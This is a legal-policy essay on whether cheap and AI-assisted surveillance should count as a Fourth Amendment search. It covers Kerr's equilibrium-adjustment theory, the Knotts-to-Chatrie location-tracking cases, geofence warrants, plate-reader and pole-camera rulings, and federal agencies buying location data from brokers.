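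The prices also depend partly on business policy. T-Mobile charged more than ninety times what Sprint did for 28 days of a customer's location. Both prices are low enough to fail the test when compared with the cost of using a beeper, but it would be strange if a constitutional right ever depended on a phone company's fees.

Christopher Slobogin raised a version of the baseline problem when he accused Kerr of trying to restore the law of 1791. Kerr answered in *Defending Equilibrium-Adjustment* that the relevant time is just before the technology changed, whenever that was. He conceded that judges can choose different reference points and that his theory does not settle hard cases, but he saw this as realistic rather than as a defect. Two judges who both accept the theory could therefore disagree about whether using a model to read public posts calls for any adjustment.

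Gradual change makes the choice harder. If three successive AI models each cut the cost of reading by a factor of five, the total fall is 125-fold, but no single step is tenfold. Expectations of privacy also fall along with prices. The *Kyllo* majority protected homes from thermal imagers "at least" while the devices were not in general public use, but Kerr noted that by 2011 simple versions were selling as thermometers for about $50. Language models are already in general public use. Soltani warns in *The Cost of Surveillance* that once the cost approaches zero, outdated laws will be the only limit left.

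Courts or legislators can manage this problem by considering cost only once, as evidence that a limit has disappeared, and then writing a rule that doesn't mention prices. For example, a warrant requirement for GPS tracking still applies when trackers get cheaper. The natural baseline is the most recent date when the method was too expensive to use on the general public. Choosing that date takes judgement, but courts already use judgement to decide what counts as probable cause.

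Another option is to stop basing the law on cost. Ferguson (2021), in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, would have lawmakers assume that officials will abuse any new power to watch people, then decide what checks are needed. This would suit the Minnesota observers' case better than a test based only on what AI has made cheaper, which would miss ordinary registration lookups. But officials can abuse almost any tool, so the assumption alone does not help a legislature decide which ones to worry about most. Ferguson's answer is to require several overlapping checks, including local oversight and rights that individuals can enforce.

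### Judges or legislators?

Even if the law should change, judges may be the wrong people to change it. Kerr himself thinks they should usually wait until a technology and its uses have settled. His main example is *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat wiretapping as a search while the telephone was still fairly new. The Court didn't correct this until *Katz*, 39 years later. Kerr suspects that it would have treated wiretapping as a search sooner if it had declined to rule in 1928.

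He also expects early rulings to discourage legislators from acting, since they may assume that the courts have dealt with the problem. Mistaken rulings have also become harder to undo. Since *Davis v. United States* (2011), prosecutors can generally keep evidence that police gathered in reliance on binding precedent, even if the defendant persuades the court to overturn that precedent. Defendants therefore have less reason to challenge precedent. Legislators can revise their rules at any time. Justice Antonin Scalia called judicial caution of this kind "a feeble excuse for disregard of duty".

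Kerr's advice that courts wait for a technology to stabilize is hard to follow for AI, which shows no sign of stabilizing. The share of people that models could identify from one set of interviews more than doubled in fifteen months. Courts may wait a very long time, and in the meantime agencies remain free to build systems and grow used to them. Surden gives nearly the opposite advice, to act before a technology spreads.

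The two fit together if legislators act early and judges act late. Legislators are also better placed to deal with programmes that examine everyone, because courts can act only when someone brings a case, and most people profiled by a model will never find out. These are reasons for legislators to act, but much weaker reasons for judges to hold back when legislators have done nothing.

### If only a machine reads

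Analysis by AI may be less intrusive than the human work it replaces, contrary to a premise of the objections so far. If a model reads a million people's posts and reports three of them, officials learn about three people. A human team doing the same job would learn private details about all million, and some of its members would gossip or recognise a neighbour. On this view, automation improves privacy, and cheaper machine reading is no cause for alarm.

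American law on drug-sniffing dogs lends the argument some support. A dog's sniff of a car for narcotics does not count as a search, because it reveals only whether illegal drugs are present. *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a note in the Harvard Law Review, compares the dogs with a hypothetical program that scans all the personal data available to the government and flags someone who has bought fertiliser and a large truck and emailed a Lebanese address. An agent then pulls the person's bank records, purchases, web history and recent contacts, and learns that the person is a farmer who was asking an uncle for advice.

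The dog reacts to something illegal, whereas every fact that triggered this program was innocent. The flag also led directly to a person reading the farmer's records, so the machine's reading was just the first stage of an ordinary investigation. In the earlier example of a screen for 100 targets among a million people, 9,999 innocent people would be in the farmer's position.

The argument is much stronger for the roughly 990,000 people whom the screen clears, but only if the agency keeps nothing the model wrote about them. Unlike a drug dog, a language model can produce a written summary of each person's politics and health, and if the summaries stay on file, any official with access can read them later.

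Courts have recently disagreed about how to measure the size of a search when the government runs a filter through a huge database, a related question that Kerr takes up in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The measure might depend on the size of the database, how the filter is set or how many results come out. Counting only the results favours the machine-reading argument, since a scan of a million files that returns three would be a very small search. That is plausible when the filter looks for one fixed thing, but less so when an official can use a language model to ask a different question of the same files the next day. The protester might be missing from a list of suspected smugglers but near the top of a list of people who have criticised the immigration authorities.

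In *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court refused to distinguish automatic switchboards from human operators, which also counts against the idea that surveillance is harmless when only a machine reads the messages. If giving information to a company's machine counts as disclosing it, it is hard to see why a government machine reading someone's messages wouldn't count as the government reading them.

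## When does cheap tracking become a search under the US Constitution?

The Supreme Court has treated the falling cost of surveillance as a reason to extend the Fourth Amendment, mainly to tools that show where people go. In 1983 it allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper without a warrant. In June 2026 it held that police conducted a search when they obtained two hours of a man's phone location data from Google. The law changed over four cases.

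| Case | Tool | Tracking at issue | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Knotts* (1983) | Radio beeper | One car journey | No |
| *Jones* (2012) | GPS tracker on a car | 28 days | Yes |
| *Carpenter* (2018) | Phone company's cell-site records | Seven days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* (2026) | Google's Location History | Two hours | Yes |

### A beeper in a drum

Minnesota officers suspected a man of buying chemicals to make illegal drugs. With the seller's consent, they hid a beeper in a drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it into Wisconsin. They lost sight of the car on the way, but the signal led them to Leroy Knotts's cabin.

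In *United States v. Knotts*, the Supreme Court held that using a beeper to follow a car on public roads was not a search, because anyone on those roads could see where the car went. Knotts, the defendant, had warned that the ruling would let officials watch any citizen at any time. The Court replied that "different constitutional principles" might apply if technology ever made such surveillance possible. It did not say what those principles were or how much surveillance would trigger them.

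### "Difficult and costly"

*United States v. Jones* concerned a Washington nightclub owner whom police suspected of dealing cocaine. Agents attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep he drove, after their warrant for it had expired, and logged its movements for 28 days. Every justice agreed that this was a search, but they gave two different reasons. Five relied on the fact that agents had physically attached a device to private property. Five would have held that such long tracking invaded Jones's privacy even without the trespass. (Justice Sonia Sotomayor belonged to both groups.)

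Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four of the justices who relied on privacy, noted that before computers, following somebody for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". For that reason, he argued, people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording every trip they made for a month. He accepted that shorter tracking on public streets was different but did not say exactly where the line fell. Sotomayor was less comfortable with short tracking, since a single trip to an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be revealing.

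Alito's argument is about what people expect, so it is narrower than a rule against cheap surveillance. The old cost of following people matters because it shaped what they believed about their privacy. His reasoning was not binding in 2012 because the majority opinion rested on the trespass.

### Records of everybody

Six years later it became part of a majority opinion in the case of Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a series of robberies of Radio Shack and other shops. Whenever a phone connects to a cell site, the phone company records the time and the site, which gives a rough location. Investigators ordered two companies to hand over Carpenter's records without a warrant. One of the orders covered seven days, and the records put him near the robberies when they happened.

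The majority in *Carpenter v. United States* repeated Alito's sentence about cost and went further. A GPS tracker collects data only once the police attach it, so they must already have a suspect. But phone companies keep records on nearly everyone, and the police can go back through them "easily and cheaply", as the Supreme Court put it when summarising the case in *Chatrie*. Someone who becomes a suspect today has in effect been under surveillance for as long as the records go back.

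The majority also declined to apply the third-party doctrine. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than dialled numbers or bank slips, and that people do not really choose to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it is switched on and carried. But it called its decision narrow, holding only that obtaining seven days of records was a search and leaving open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

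### Nineteen phones, then nine, then three

In May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. He had apparently been talking on a phone beforehand, according to witnesses and camera footage, but the police could not identify him. More than three weeks later they obtained a geofence warrant addressed to Google. Such a warrant orders a company to identify the phones that were in a given area at a given time.

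At the time, Google ran an optional service called Location History, which more than 500 million people had turned on. It combined GPS with signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth beacons and cell sites to record a phone's position about every two minutes. It kept recording when the phone was not in use, and even after the owner deleted the app used to turn it on.

The police drew a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union. Google first sent them an hour of location data, without names, for the 19 users inside it. The officers selected nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, including movements outside the circle. The officers then chose three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards.

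The officers narrowed the list from 19 users to nine because Google insisted. They had first asked for the further data and account details of all 19, as Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion. The warrant said only that they would "attempt" to narrow the list. Three of the nine users had travelled to or from homes, a school or a hospital, and the police received those movements too.

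In her majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Jackson, Justice Elena Kagan found the case for protection at least as strong as in *Carpenter*. Cell-site records had placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. Location History placed Chatrie within about 20 metres and could estimate which floor of a building he was on. It typically took 720 readings a day, compared with an average of 101 for Carpenter. Users also consulted it as a kind of diary, to find a restaurant they had liked or see how far they had walked, so they had more reason to think of it as their own.

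### Why two hours was enough

The government mainly argued that two hours of tracking reveals too little to count as a search. It relied on *Knotts*, in which the police had also tracked someone for only a few hours.

Kagan replied that short periods of tracking can be very revealing, especially when the police choose the place. With a geofence they can find out who attended a gun show or a political rally. She also denied that an intrusion has to go far enough to count as a search. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted 18 minutes. The defence lawyers' association NACDL told its members there is now no "grace period" for short-term surveillance.

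The government also conceded that using phone data to follow someone into a private home, even for two hours, would probably be a search. It argued that this did not matter because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought the concession defeated the government's argument, because officers cannot know where a person went before they request the data.

Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but was not persuaded by this reasoning. He asked why an hour or two of digital tracking should invade Chatrie's privacy when an officer could have followed him for the same time without a warrant. Cost does not explain the difference if digital tracking is compared with following one man. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, two hours of pursuit in five cars would cost $550, which any police force could afford.

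Kagan answered that the database lets the police go through everyone's movements and pick whichever two hours they want, so asking for only two hours is a convenience to them rather than a limit on their power. Officers in June 2019 could not have gone back to follow an unknown man in May, however many agents they hired. On this reasoning, *Chatrie* is about a new ability to look back at everybody who was in a place, more than about an old method becoming cheaper.

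It is less clear how useful that ability had been to the police. Kerr (2026) argued in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* that Location History had not shifted power to the police enough to justify extending *Carpenter*. He quoted a former Google official who had helped write the company's policy on these warrants and called them little more than "investigative lottery tickets". Yet Google received more than 11,000 in 2020, up from 982 in 2018. The majority acknowledged the uncertainty but judged the tool by what it could reveal. That seems right for a privacy rule, because the people whose movements the police examine lose the same privacy whether or not the robber is among them.

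### Did Chatrie choose to share his location?

The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered to be tracked. Every phone creates cell-site records, but he had to switch Location History on, and only about a third of account holders had done so. Kerr agreed with the government because he reads *Carpenter* as protecting people from having to choose between modern life and constant surveillance, and he thinks people could live a modern life without Location History.

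Kagan noted that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned some of them that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often the service would record their location or that the police might obtain the records. She also thought it unworkable to make constitutional rights depend on how many people use a feature. The government had suggested that the case would be much closer if 80% of users had enabled the service. Under that approach, people could not know their rights without checking Google's statistics.

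Her broader reply was that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and that they do not give up their privacy against the government by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do". This reasoning could apply well beyond maps. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), a commentary from the University of North Carolina's School of Government, gives the example of Starbucks, whose app collects precise locations and whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long the company keeps them. Police would now normally need a warrant to demand those records. The same should be true of the weather app's log of the protester's Saturday, although agencies maintain that they can buy such data without a warrant.

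### A different route, and three dissents

Gorsuch would have reached the same result through property law. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his Location History, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access. To Gorsuch, these rights made the records Chatrie's "effects", which the Fourth Amendment protects by name. Chatrie still owned the records when Google stored them, just as a driver still owns a car after handing the keys to a valet.

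A property test would avoid having judges guess what society expects, but its result would depend heavily on the details of a company's service. Kerr read the same facts and doubted that users had enough control, because he thought they could delete an entry but not change the location it recorded. The test would also do little for people whose movements are in records they have never seen and cannot edit, such as police scans of license plates.

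Alito, whose sentence about cost the majority relied on, dissented. He had written in 2012 about a month of tracking, and he thought two hours at a public place was permitted under the line he drew then. He complained that all that now matters is whether a technology lets police obtain location easily in a way they once could not. He also asked why a phone's location deserves protection when bank records do not, since card payments can show which clinic, church or bar somebody visits. Kagan did not offer a general test for distinguishing the two. The next case could concern purchase histories, web searches or payment logs.

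Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with most of Alito's analysis but, unlike him, did not object to *Carpenter*. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent in which Alito argued that the justices should not have decided the case. Alito thought the ruling was pointless partly because Google had moved Location History onto users' phones in July 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants. That change ended this practice without any court ordering it, but it does not help people whose other apps still send their locations to a company's servers.

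### Back in the Fourth Circuit

The majority decided only that there had been a search. It sent the question of whether the warrant made the search lawful back to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states. That court must now consider whether the warrant met the requirements of probable cause and precise description at each of its three steps.

When the full Fourth Circuit heard the geofence case in 2025, it split seven to seven on whether there had been a search. According to the law firm Venable's *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025), Judge Nicole Berner would have held that the first step, which produced data without names, was not a search, but would have required a warrant for the other two. Kerr takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that if there was a search, it took place when Google supplied the movements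 at the first two steps, and that the names at the third were ordinary account information. He doubts that removing names protects people much, because records about an account can easily be linked to a person. The deanonymization experiments support him on that point.

Jackson and Sotomayor would already have held the second and third steps invalid, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. Kerr thinks the first step was lawful but is unsure about the second. He suggests a court could instead authorise one request and restrict how officers use the data about bystanders.

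Chatrie also argues that the first step was a general warrant, because Google had to scan millions of people's records to find the 19. Another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, accepted that argument in 2024 in *United States v. Smith*. Kerr rejects it, comparing the filter to a key that tries many locks and reveals nothing about the doors it fails to open. That comparison works well for a program that checks coordinates, but it would be harder to apply to a language model looking for suspicious behaviour, which has to interpret each person's records before it can reject them.

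Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad. On 20 October 2026, Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026) reported that the court had scheduled argument.

Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing. Under the good-faith exception, courts admit evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. According to NC Criminal Law, the exception will "almost certainly" apply. The Fourth Circuit could therefore uphold his conviction without settling what makes a geofence warrant valid.

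### One tile or the whole mosaic

*Jones* and *Carpenter* left judges with an awkward question: if an officer may watch one car journey without a warrant but needs one to watch a month of journeys, when does the watching become a search? Under the mosaic theory, there is such a point, because many observations can together be a search even if none is a search alone.

The theory comes from an earlier stage of the *Jones* litigation. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington reasoned that Jones had not exposed a month of movements to the public, because no stranger was likely to see all of them. It also treated the aggregation of those movements as a constitutional harm, because the whole reveals things that the parts do not. An observer learns little from a woman's single visit to a gynaecologist, but if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later, the observer can draw a conclusion that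 neither trip would support by itself.

Kerr thinks judges cannot apply the theory coherently because nobody knows how much surveillance is too much. If a week of records requires a warrant, he asks whether the police may request six days and 23 hours, and then do it again. A rule against repeated requests would need another rule about how long the police must wait between them. He says that after 15 years of trying, lower courts have mostly looked back at what the police did and asked whether it felt like a search.

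Under the mosaic theory, officers might take a series of lawful steps and learn only at trial that the last one had turned the series into a search. Probable cause is vague too, so vagueness alone is not a decisive objection to the theory, but officers can ask a judge whether they have probable cause before they act.

Kerr's deeper objection is that how revealing a new fact is depends on what the police already know. An officer who knows nothing else about a driver learns little from a plate read outside a clinic, but one who has her calendar learns a great deal. AI makes this problem worse for the mosaic theory, because an agency might hold all the pieces for years before a model combines them, and then no single acquisition completes the mosaic. The theory at least identifies the harm in that case, even if courts would struggle to say when the search took place.

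In *Chatrie*, mosaic reasoning helped the government. If only a long series of observations is a search, a short one is not, and two hours seemed short. Kerr filed a brief supporting the government but urged the justices not to accept this argument. Kagan raised much the same practical problems, asking when the count of hours would restart and whether state and federal investigators could each track someone up to the limit. She and Kerr both rejected a threshold but disagreed about whether all such tracking should count as a search or none of it should.

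*Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. This is largely right for phone location data that police demand from a company, because if two hours of data are protected, courts don't need to decide whether six days are. But the theory's central concern survives in Kagan's reasoning. She protected a small sample of Chatrie's movements because of the complete record from which the police could have taken it.

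The decision could work against privacy for other kinds of data. Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of the quantity of information the government obtains. A police department could argue from this that if one photograph of a licence plate is not a search, ten thousand are not either. Defendants would reply that Kagan also endorsed the privacy reasoning in *Jones*, which concerned a car on public roads, where no individual journey was private. The opinion supports both arguments, so the mosaic theory still matters wherever police build a record from things that anyone could see.

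### How many cameras make a tracker?

Plate readers are the most common example of cheap tracking. *Knotts* favours the police, because the cameras record cars on public roads and cannot follow a driver indoors. Kagan called the limit to public roads "crucial" to *Knotts*. But *Jones* and *Carpenter* favour the driver, because a network of cameras records everyone and lets officers look up where a car has been.

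Courts have mostly resolved this by asking how complete the record is. In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts police used four license plate cameras on the two bridges to Cape Cod to track a suspected heroin dealer's crossings. The state's highest court held that this was not a search, because the cameras showed so little of his life. It added that looking up someone's past movements would be a search if there were enough cameras in enough places, but it did not say how many. This reasoning applies the mosaic theory to license plates.

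A harder case arose in Norfolk, Virginia, where two residents sued the city over its 176 Flock cameras. City records showed that the cameras had logged one plaintiff, Lee Schmidt, 526 times between mid-February and early July 2025. That is about four times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone and 720 for Location History. In January 2026 a federal trial judge ruled for the city because the cameras could not track the whole of a person's movements.

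The judge ruled five months before *Chatrie*, and part of the judge's reasoning now looks weaker. A city can no longer assume that a small amount of location data is harmless. Four readings a day could still show that Schmidt drove past the same clinic every Tuesday. But at four readings a day, a plate network does not yet track a person as closely as a phone does. It misses most of a journey and everything a driver does on foot, and it may not show who was driving.

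It is also unclear which cameras a court should count. Norfolk's police might be able to search other forces' cameras as well as their own, if those forces share access. A judge who looks only at the city's cameras will see gaps in coverage that an officer with access to several networks may not have. Looking up the protester's plate at one camera on one Saturday will probably remain lawful under *Knotts*. A request for everywhere her car has been in the past month, across every network an agency can reach, is much closer to *Jones*. A workable rule would therefore probably have to depend on the query rather than the cameras.

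### Planes over Baltimore and cameras on poles

The court now reconsidering Chatrie's warrant has already heard a case about aerial surveillance of a city. In 2020, Baltimore's police hired a company to fly planes over the city during the day and photograph about 90% of it every second. Each person appeared as a single pixel. Analysts could start at a crime scene and follow the pixels backward and forward in time to see where people had come from and where they went.

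In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit held by eight votes to seven that using the city's aerial surveillance data was a search. The police argued that nobody could identify a person who appeared as a single pixel, and that the tracks broke off each night. The majority answered that most people start and end the day at home, so analysts could often work out who a pixel was, particularly with help from cameras and plate readers on the ground. The majority was describing deanonymization, which language models have since made less laborious.

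The majority also placed the search unusually late, when the police accessed the data rather than when the planes photographed everyone, because access was what let the police deduce people's movements. A court that followed this reasoning could examine how an agency uses a stored archive as well as how it collected the data, though the ruling binds only courts in the Fourth Circuit.

Judges have been much more tolerant of a camera that stays in one place. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), police had pointed cameras on poles at the outside of an Illinois man's house for about 18 months. The Seventh Circuit held that this was not a search, because the cameras showed only what a passer-by could have seen, though it was uneasy about where such reasoning might lead. Colorado's supreme court held that year that three months of filming over a suspect's fence was a search. In 2022 the judges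 of the First Circuit divided evenly on whether eight months of filming a Massachusetts house was a search.

*Tuggle* is hard to reconcile with the sentence about cost. At $50 an hour, a single agent watching the house around the clock for 18 months would cost more than $650,000, and no police force would have paid that for an ordinary drugs case. If expense determined how much privacy people could expect, using the cameras should have counted as a search. The Seventh Circuit instead gave weight to what the cameras recorded, which was one place rather than a person's movements around a city. *Carpenter* supported that distinction, since the majority said it was not calling ordinary security cameras into question.

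In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr observed that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home. This is a strange result, because the Fourth Amendment mentions homes by name. Police in the Seventh Circuit can film visitors to someone's front door for 18 months without a warrant, but they need one to demand two hours of that person's phone location data.

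AI may undermine the distinction between watching one place and watching many. Footage from a single camera used to reveal only what happened in one place, partly because nobody had time to compare it with footage from a thousand others. If software can find the same woman with a green rucksack in all of it, the cameras together begin to track people across a city, as the planes did in Baltimore. But a judge who considers each camera separately will not find a search, because each is still an ordinary security camera.

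### Words anyone can read

The protester's forum posts are even harder to protect. The reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* depended on location records being very revealing and on people not truly sharing them. Her posts may well reveal her politics and her health, but she wrote them for strangers to read. Gorsuch's property test would not help her much either, because she let anyone read them.

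A forum user's best argument would be the one that succeeded for Jones in the appeals court, that no stranger would ever take in everything she had exposed. The argument is weaker when she has posted on a single forum, because forums often list all of a user's posts under one name and a curious reader could go through them in an evening, whereas nobody could casually observe a month of car journeys. It is stronger if she has written under different names on several sites and an agency uses a model to work out that the names are all hers, because no ordinary reader would have connected them.

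Putting her real name to the posts also raises the question of whether an inference can be a search. In *Kyllo*, the thermal imaging case, the Supreme Court found a search even though the agents had to infer what was happening inside the house from the heat outside. The Court repeated in *Carpenter* that relying on inference does not excuse a search. But in both cases officials had first obtained something that was not open to the public. A model that identifies the protester from her own published words uses only public material, and the Supreme Court has never held that an inference from wholly public material is a search. To find out whether she was at the protest, officials would need a warrant to demand her phone's location from a company, but under current law they would probably not need one to have a model infer this from her later posts.

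## May the government buy data that it would need a warrant to demand?

Federal agencies already buy such data, and no court appears to have directly decided whether the Constitution allows it. *Chatrie* makes warrantless purchases of phone location data harder to defend, but the police in that case had demanded the data, and none of the justices discussed buying it. For now, the main limits are rules that the agencies and their departments set for themselves.

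### From a weather app to an agency's map

The protester's weather app needs her location to show a local forecast. Resch's Criminal Legal News article *Surveillance for Sale* describes two ways her location can reach a data broker.

One is through a software development kit, ready-made code that brokers pay app makers to include in their apps. The code can copy the phone's location whenever the app has access to it. If she has allowed background access, the code can do this even while the app is closed.

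Brokers can also get location data through advertising. When an app has space for an advert, an automated auction sells it within milliseconds. To help them decide what to bid, potential buyers receive a description of the phone, which may include its coordinates, its internet address and the app in use. Bidders who lose can still keep this information, so a broker can collect locations by taking part in auctions, without any arrangement with the app's maker. CBP, the US border agency, has acknowledged that some of its location data came from such auctions, according to a document obtained by 404 Media.

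The records carry an advertising ID, a code that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. It contains no name, but a broker can use it to join separate readings into a history of one phone's movements.

Brokers also buy from each other. Gravy Analytics combined data from many suppliers, and its subsidiary Venntel sold it to government customers. Venntel advertised more than 250 million devices and 15 billion location points a day, or about 60 points per device. That is fewer than the 101 a day that Carpenter's phone company logged, although a GPS reading is usually more precise than a cell-site record. The number also varies widely between phones, since one with many apps may produce hundreds of readings and another almost none.

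Another company, Babel Street, made the data easy to search. In its tool Locate X, an analyst draws a shape on a map, picks a period and sees which phones were there. The analyst can then see where any of those phones went before or afterwards. In 2024 the news site Krebs on Security described how a private investigator with trial access picked out phones in a New Jersey courthouse car park reserved for jurors, and followed one of them to a house. An official could do the same with the square where the protest took place. The police asked Google for much the same thing in *Chatrie*, but they needed a warrant from a magistrate and the cooperation of Google's staff.

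### What agencies have bought

The most detailed records concern CBP and ICE, because the ACLU sued to get them. CBP signed contracts with Venntel worth more than $2 million in 2019 and 2020. The spreadsheets CBP released, a small sample of the data it could access, contain about 336,000 location points, including 113,654 from a single region of the Southwest over three days.

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found more than 55,000 queries in CBP's logs and more than 16,000 in one ICE supplier's logs. Both agencies and the Secret Service had failed to follow the department's privacy policies, and a CBP employee had used the data to track coworkers.

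The department's privacy staff had raised concerns, and at one point the acting privacy officer halted every project that used Venntel's data because of unanswered legal questions. CBP later said it had ended its contract after the 2023 financial year, and ICE said in January 2024 that it had stopped using such data. But in autumn 2025 ICE signed a $2.3 million contract with another company, PenLink, for tools that include a phone location search. ICE had stopped voluntarily, so it could start again without a change in the law.

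In a January 2021 paper for Congress, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) said it was funding another agency's purchases of phone location data from around the world. A report for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, quotes the paper (ODNI, 2022). The DIA moved American locations into a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from its lawyers, its compliance office and senior leaders. They had given permission five times in two and a half years. That figure is hard to compare with CBP's 55,000 queries, since one permission may cover many searches and the agencies do different work. But it suggests that an intelligence agency can use such data abroad without routinely searching it for Americans.

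Other parts of the military have bought more widely. Patel writes in Just Security that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by 100 billion records a day and in some cases includes what people read and wrote online.

The FBI's director confirmed to the Senate on 18 March 2026 that the bureau buys commercial data. In 2022, the bureau ordered 5,000 licences for a Babel Street product in a deal worth up to $27 million. The product searches social media and other open sources, so the contract does not show how much location data the bureau buys.

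### What the intelligence agencies' advisers conceded

Outside advisers finished writing the report for ODNI in January 2022, and the office released a partly redacted version in June 2023. The advisers declined to say whether the purchases were legal, but they wrote that officials could use the data to "identify every person who attended a protest or rally". They also observed that no government would have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices, yet smartphones have had that effect without the government's involvement.

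The advisers particularly criticized agencies for treating any dataset the public could buy as "publicly available", like a newspaper. They thought this comparison was out of date. People could once choose an unlisted telephone number and usually keep their names out of the newspapers, but few now know what brokers hold about them, and even fewer can avoid it.

The advisers concluded that the classification also "essentially encouraged" agencies to buy data instead of using other sources. The CIA's rules require officers to use the least intrusive technique that will work, and they place the collection of public information in the least intrusive category. Yet buying the location records of a million people may invade far more privacy than tapping one suspect's phone.

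The agencies did not have a full account of what they had bought, so the advisers first recommended making a catalogue. The advisers did not recommend a ban. Purchased data can replace riskier and more expensive spying, and foreign governments can buy it too. Foreign purchases are a good reason to worry about the market, but a weak reason for American agencies to search the data for information about Americans. Congress could respond to foreign purchases by restricting what brokers sell.

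### The case for buying

The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercial data. The government mainly argues that *Carpenter* concerned an order that a phone company had to obey, whereas a data seller chooses to sell. Officials may also look at what the public can see, and on this view that includes data on open sale, just as it includes a car on a public road.

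The Stored Communications Act of 1986 helps explain why agencies buy data from brokers. It generally bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but according to Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, whom Resch cites, it does not cover app developers or brokers. The Brennan Center describes data bought this way as "effectively laundered through a middleman". Congress has considered bills to close the gap but has not enacted one.

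The advisers to ODNI also suggested that the "special needs" doctrine, among other arguments, might support the DIA's position. This doctrine sometimes excuses officials from getting a warrant when their purpose goes beyond ordinary crime-fighting. Even if it covers intelligence agencies gathering foreign intelligence, it would not obviously cover a detective investigating a burglary.

Another argument for allowing these purchases is that the seller can consent. When two people share a home, one of them can sometimes let the police in while the other is out. By analogy, a broker with an interest in the location records could agree to hand them over. But people who share a home know that either of them can let someone in, while the protester has probably never heard of the broker. The argument would also allow too much. If a company's consent were enough, a phone company could have avoided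 the result in *Carpenter* by selling the government the records, and only the 1986 statute would have prevented the sale.

According to the ACLU, ICE distinguished its purchases from *Carpenter* in a heavily redacted two-page memo because the data was tied to advertising IDs instead of names or phone numbers. This is the weakest of the arguments, because location data can identify people even without their names. The New York Times once obtained 50 billion location points from 12 million phones and began identifying people within minutes. It followed President Trump's movements through the phone of a Secret Service agent.

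### Is a purchase less of an intrusion?

Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares the purchases to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of asking a judge for a warrant. The comparison assumes that location records deserve the same protection as a home. The government would reply that the broker, unlike the landlord selling access to someone else's rooms, is selling its own business records.

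A better argument starts from the Supreme Court's reason for protecting location records. The majority in *Carpenter* worried about what officials could learn about a person's life, and officials can learn the same things from records they buy. Payment means the company is no longer forced to hand over the records, but it does not give the person whose movements are sold any more privacy.

The comparison with an open road also has problems. The *Katz* exception for what people knowingly expose does not fit, because the protester never knowingly showed a month of her movements to a broker's customers. Venntel called its data "100 percent opt-in", but agreeing to give a weather app access to her location is very different from agreeing that the government may buy it.

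Not everyone can buy what the government buys. Venntel sold its tools to public-sector customers, and the CIA's rules say that data might not count as publicly available if a seller has tailored it so closely to government use that a private buyer could not get it. The government's argument is stronger for a dataset that anyone can buy. But Justice Marshall's warning in *Smith v. Maryland* still applies, because companies could reduce everyone's constitutional protection just by selling more data.

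The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, which can arrest and deport people. It seems odd that an advertiser or a foreign spy may buy a record that the FBI may not, but the same is true whenever a private person may do something for which an officer would need a warrant.

### How *Chatrie* helps the critics

*Chatrie* removed several of the government's fallback arguments. The Supreme Court held that even two hours of location data can be protected, so a broker's record may be protected even if it is patchy or covers only one day. A user who chose to share her location with an app is in a similar position to Chatrie, who had switched on Google's service. Justice Kagan's opinion mentions weather apps among those that rely on a phone's location. The majority also treated the first two steps as part of the search, although the data Google supplied at those steps had no names attached.

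Kagan denied that private information from ordinary phone use "then can be freely passed on to the government". This is especially useful to critics of the purchases, because a broker's sale is one way of passing such information on.

But the wording of the decision also gives the other side an argument. In her introduction, Kagan wrote that police intrude on a person's privacy when they "demand" location records. Elsewhere she wrote that they do so when they "acquire" or "access" them. A government lawyer would quote "demand", while a defence lawyer would quote "acquire" and "access". The majority probably did not choose any of these verbs with purchases in mind.

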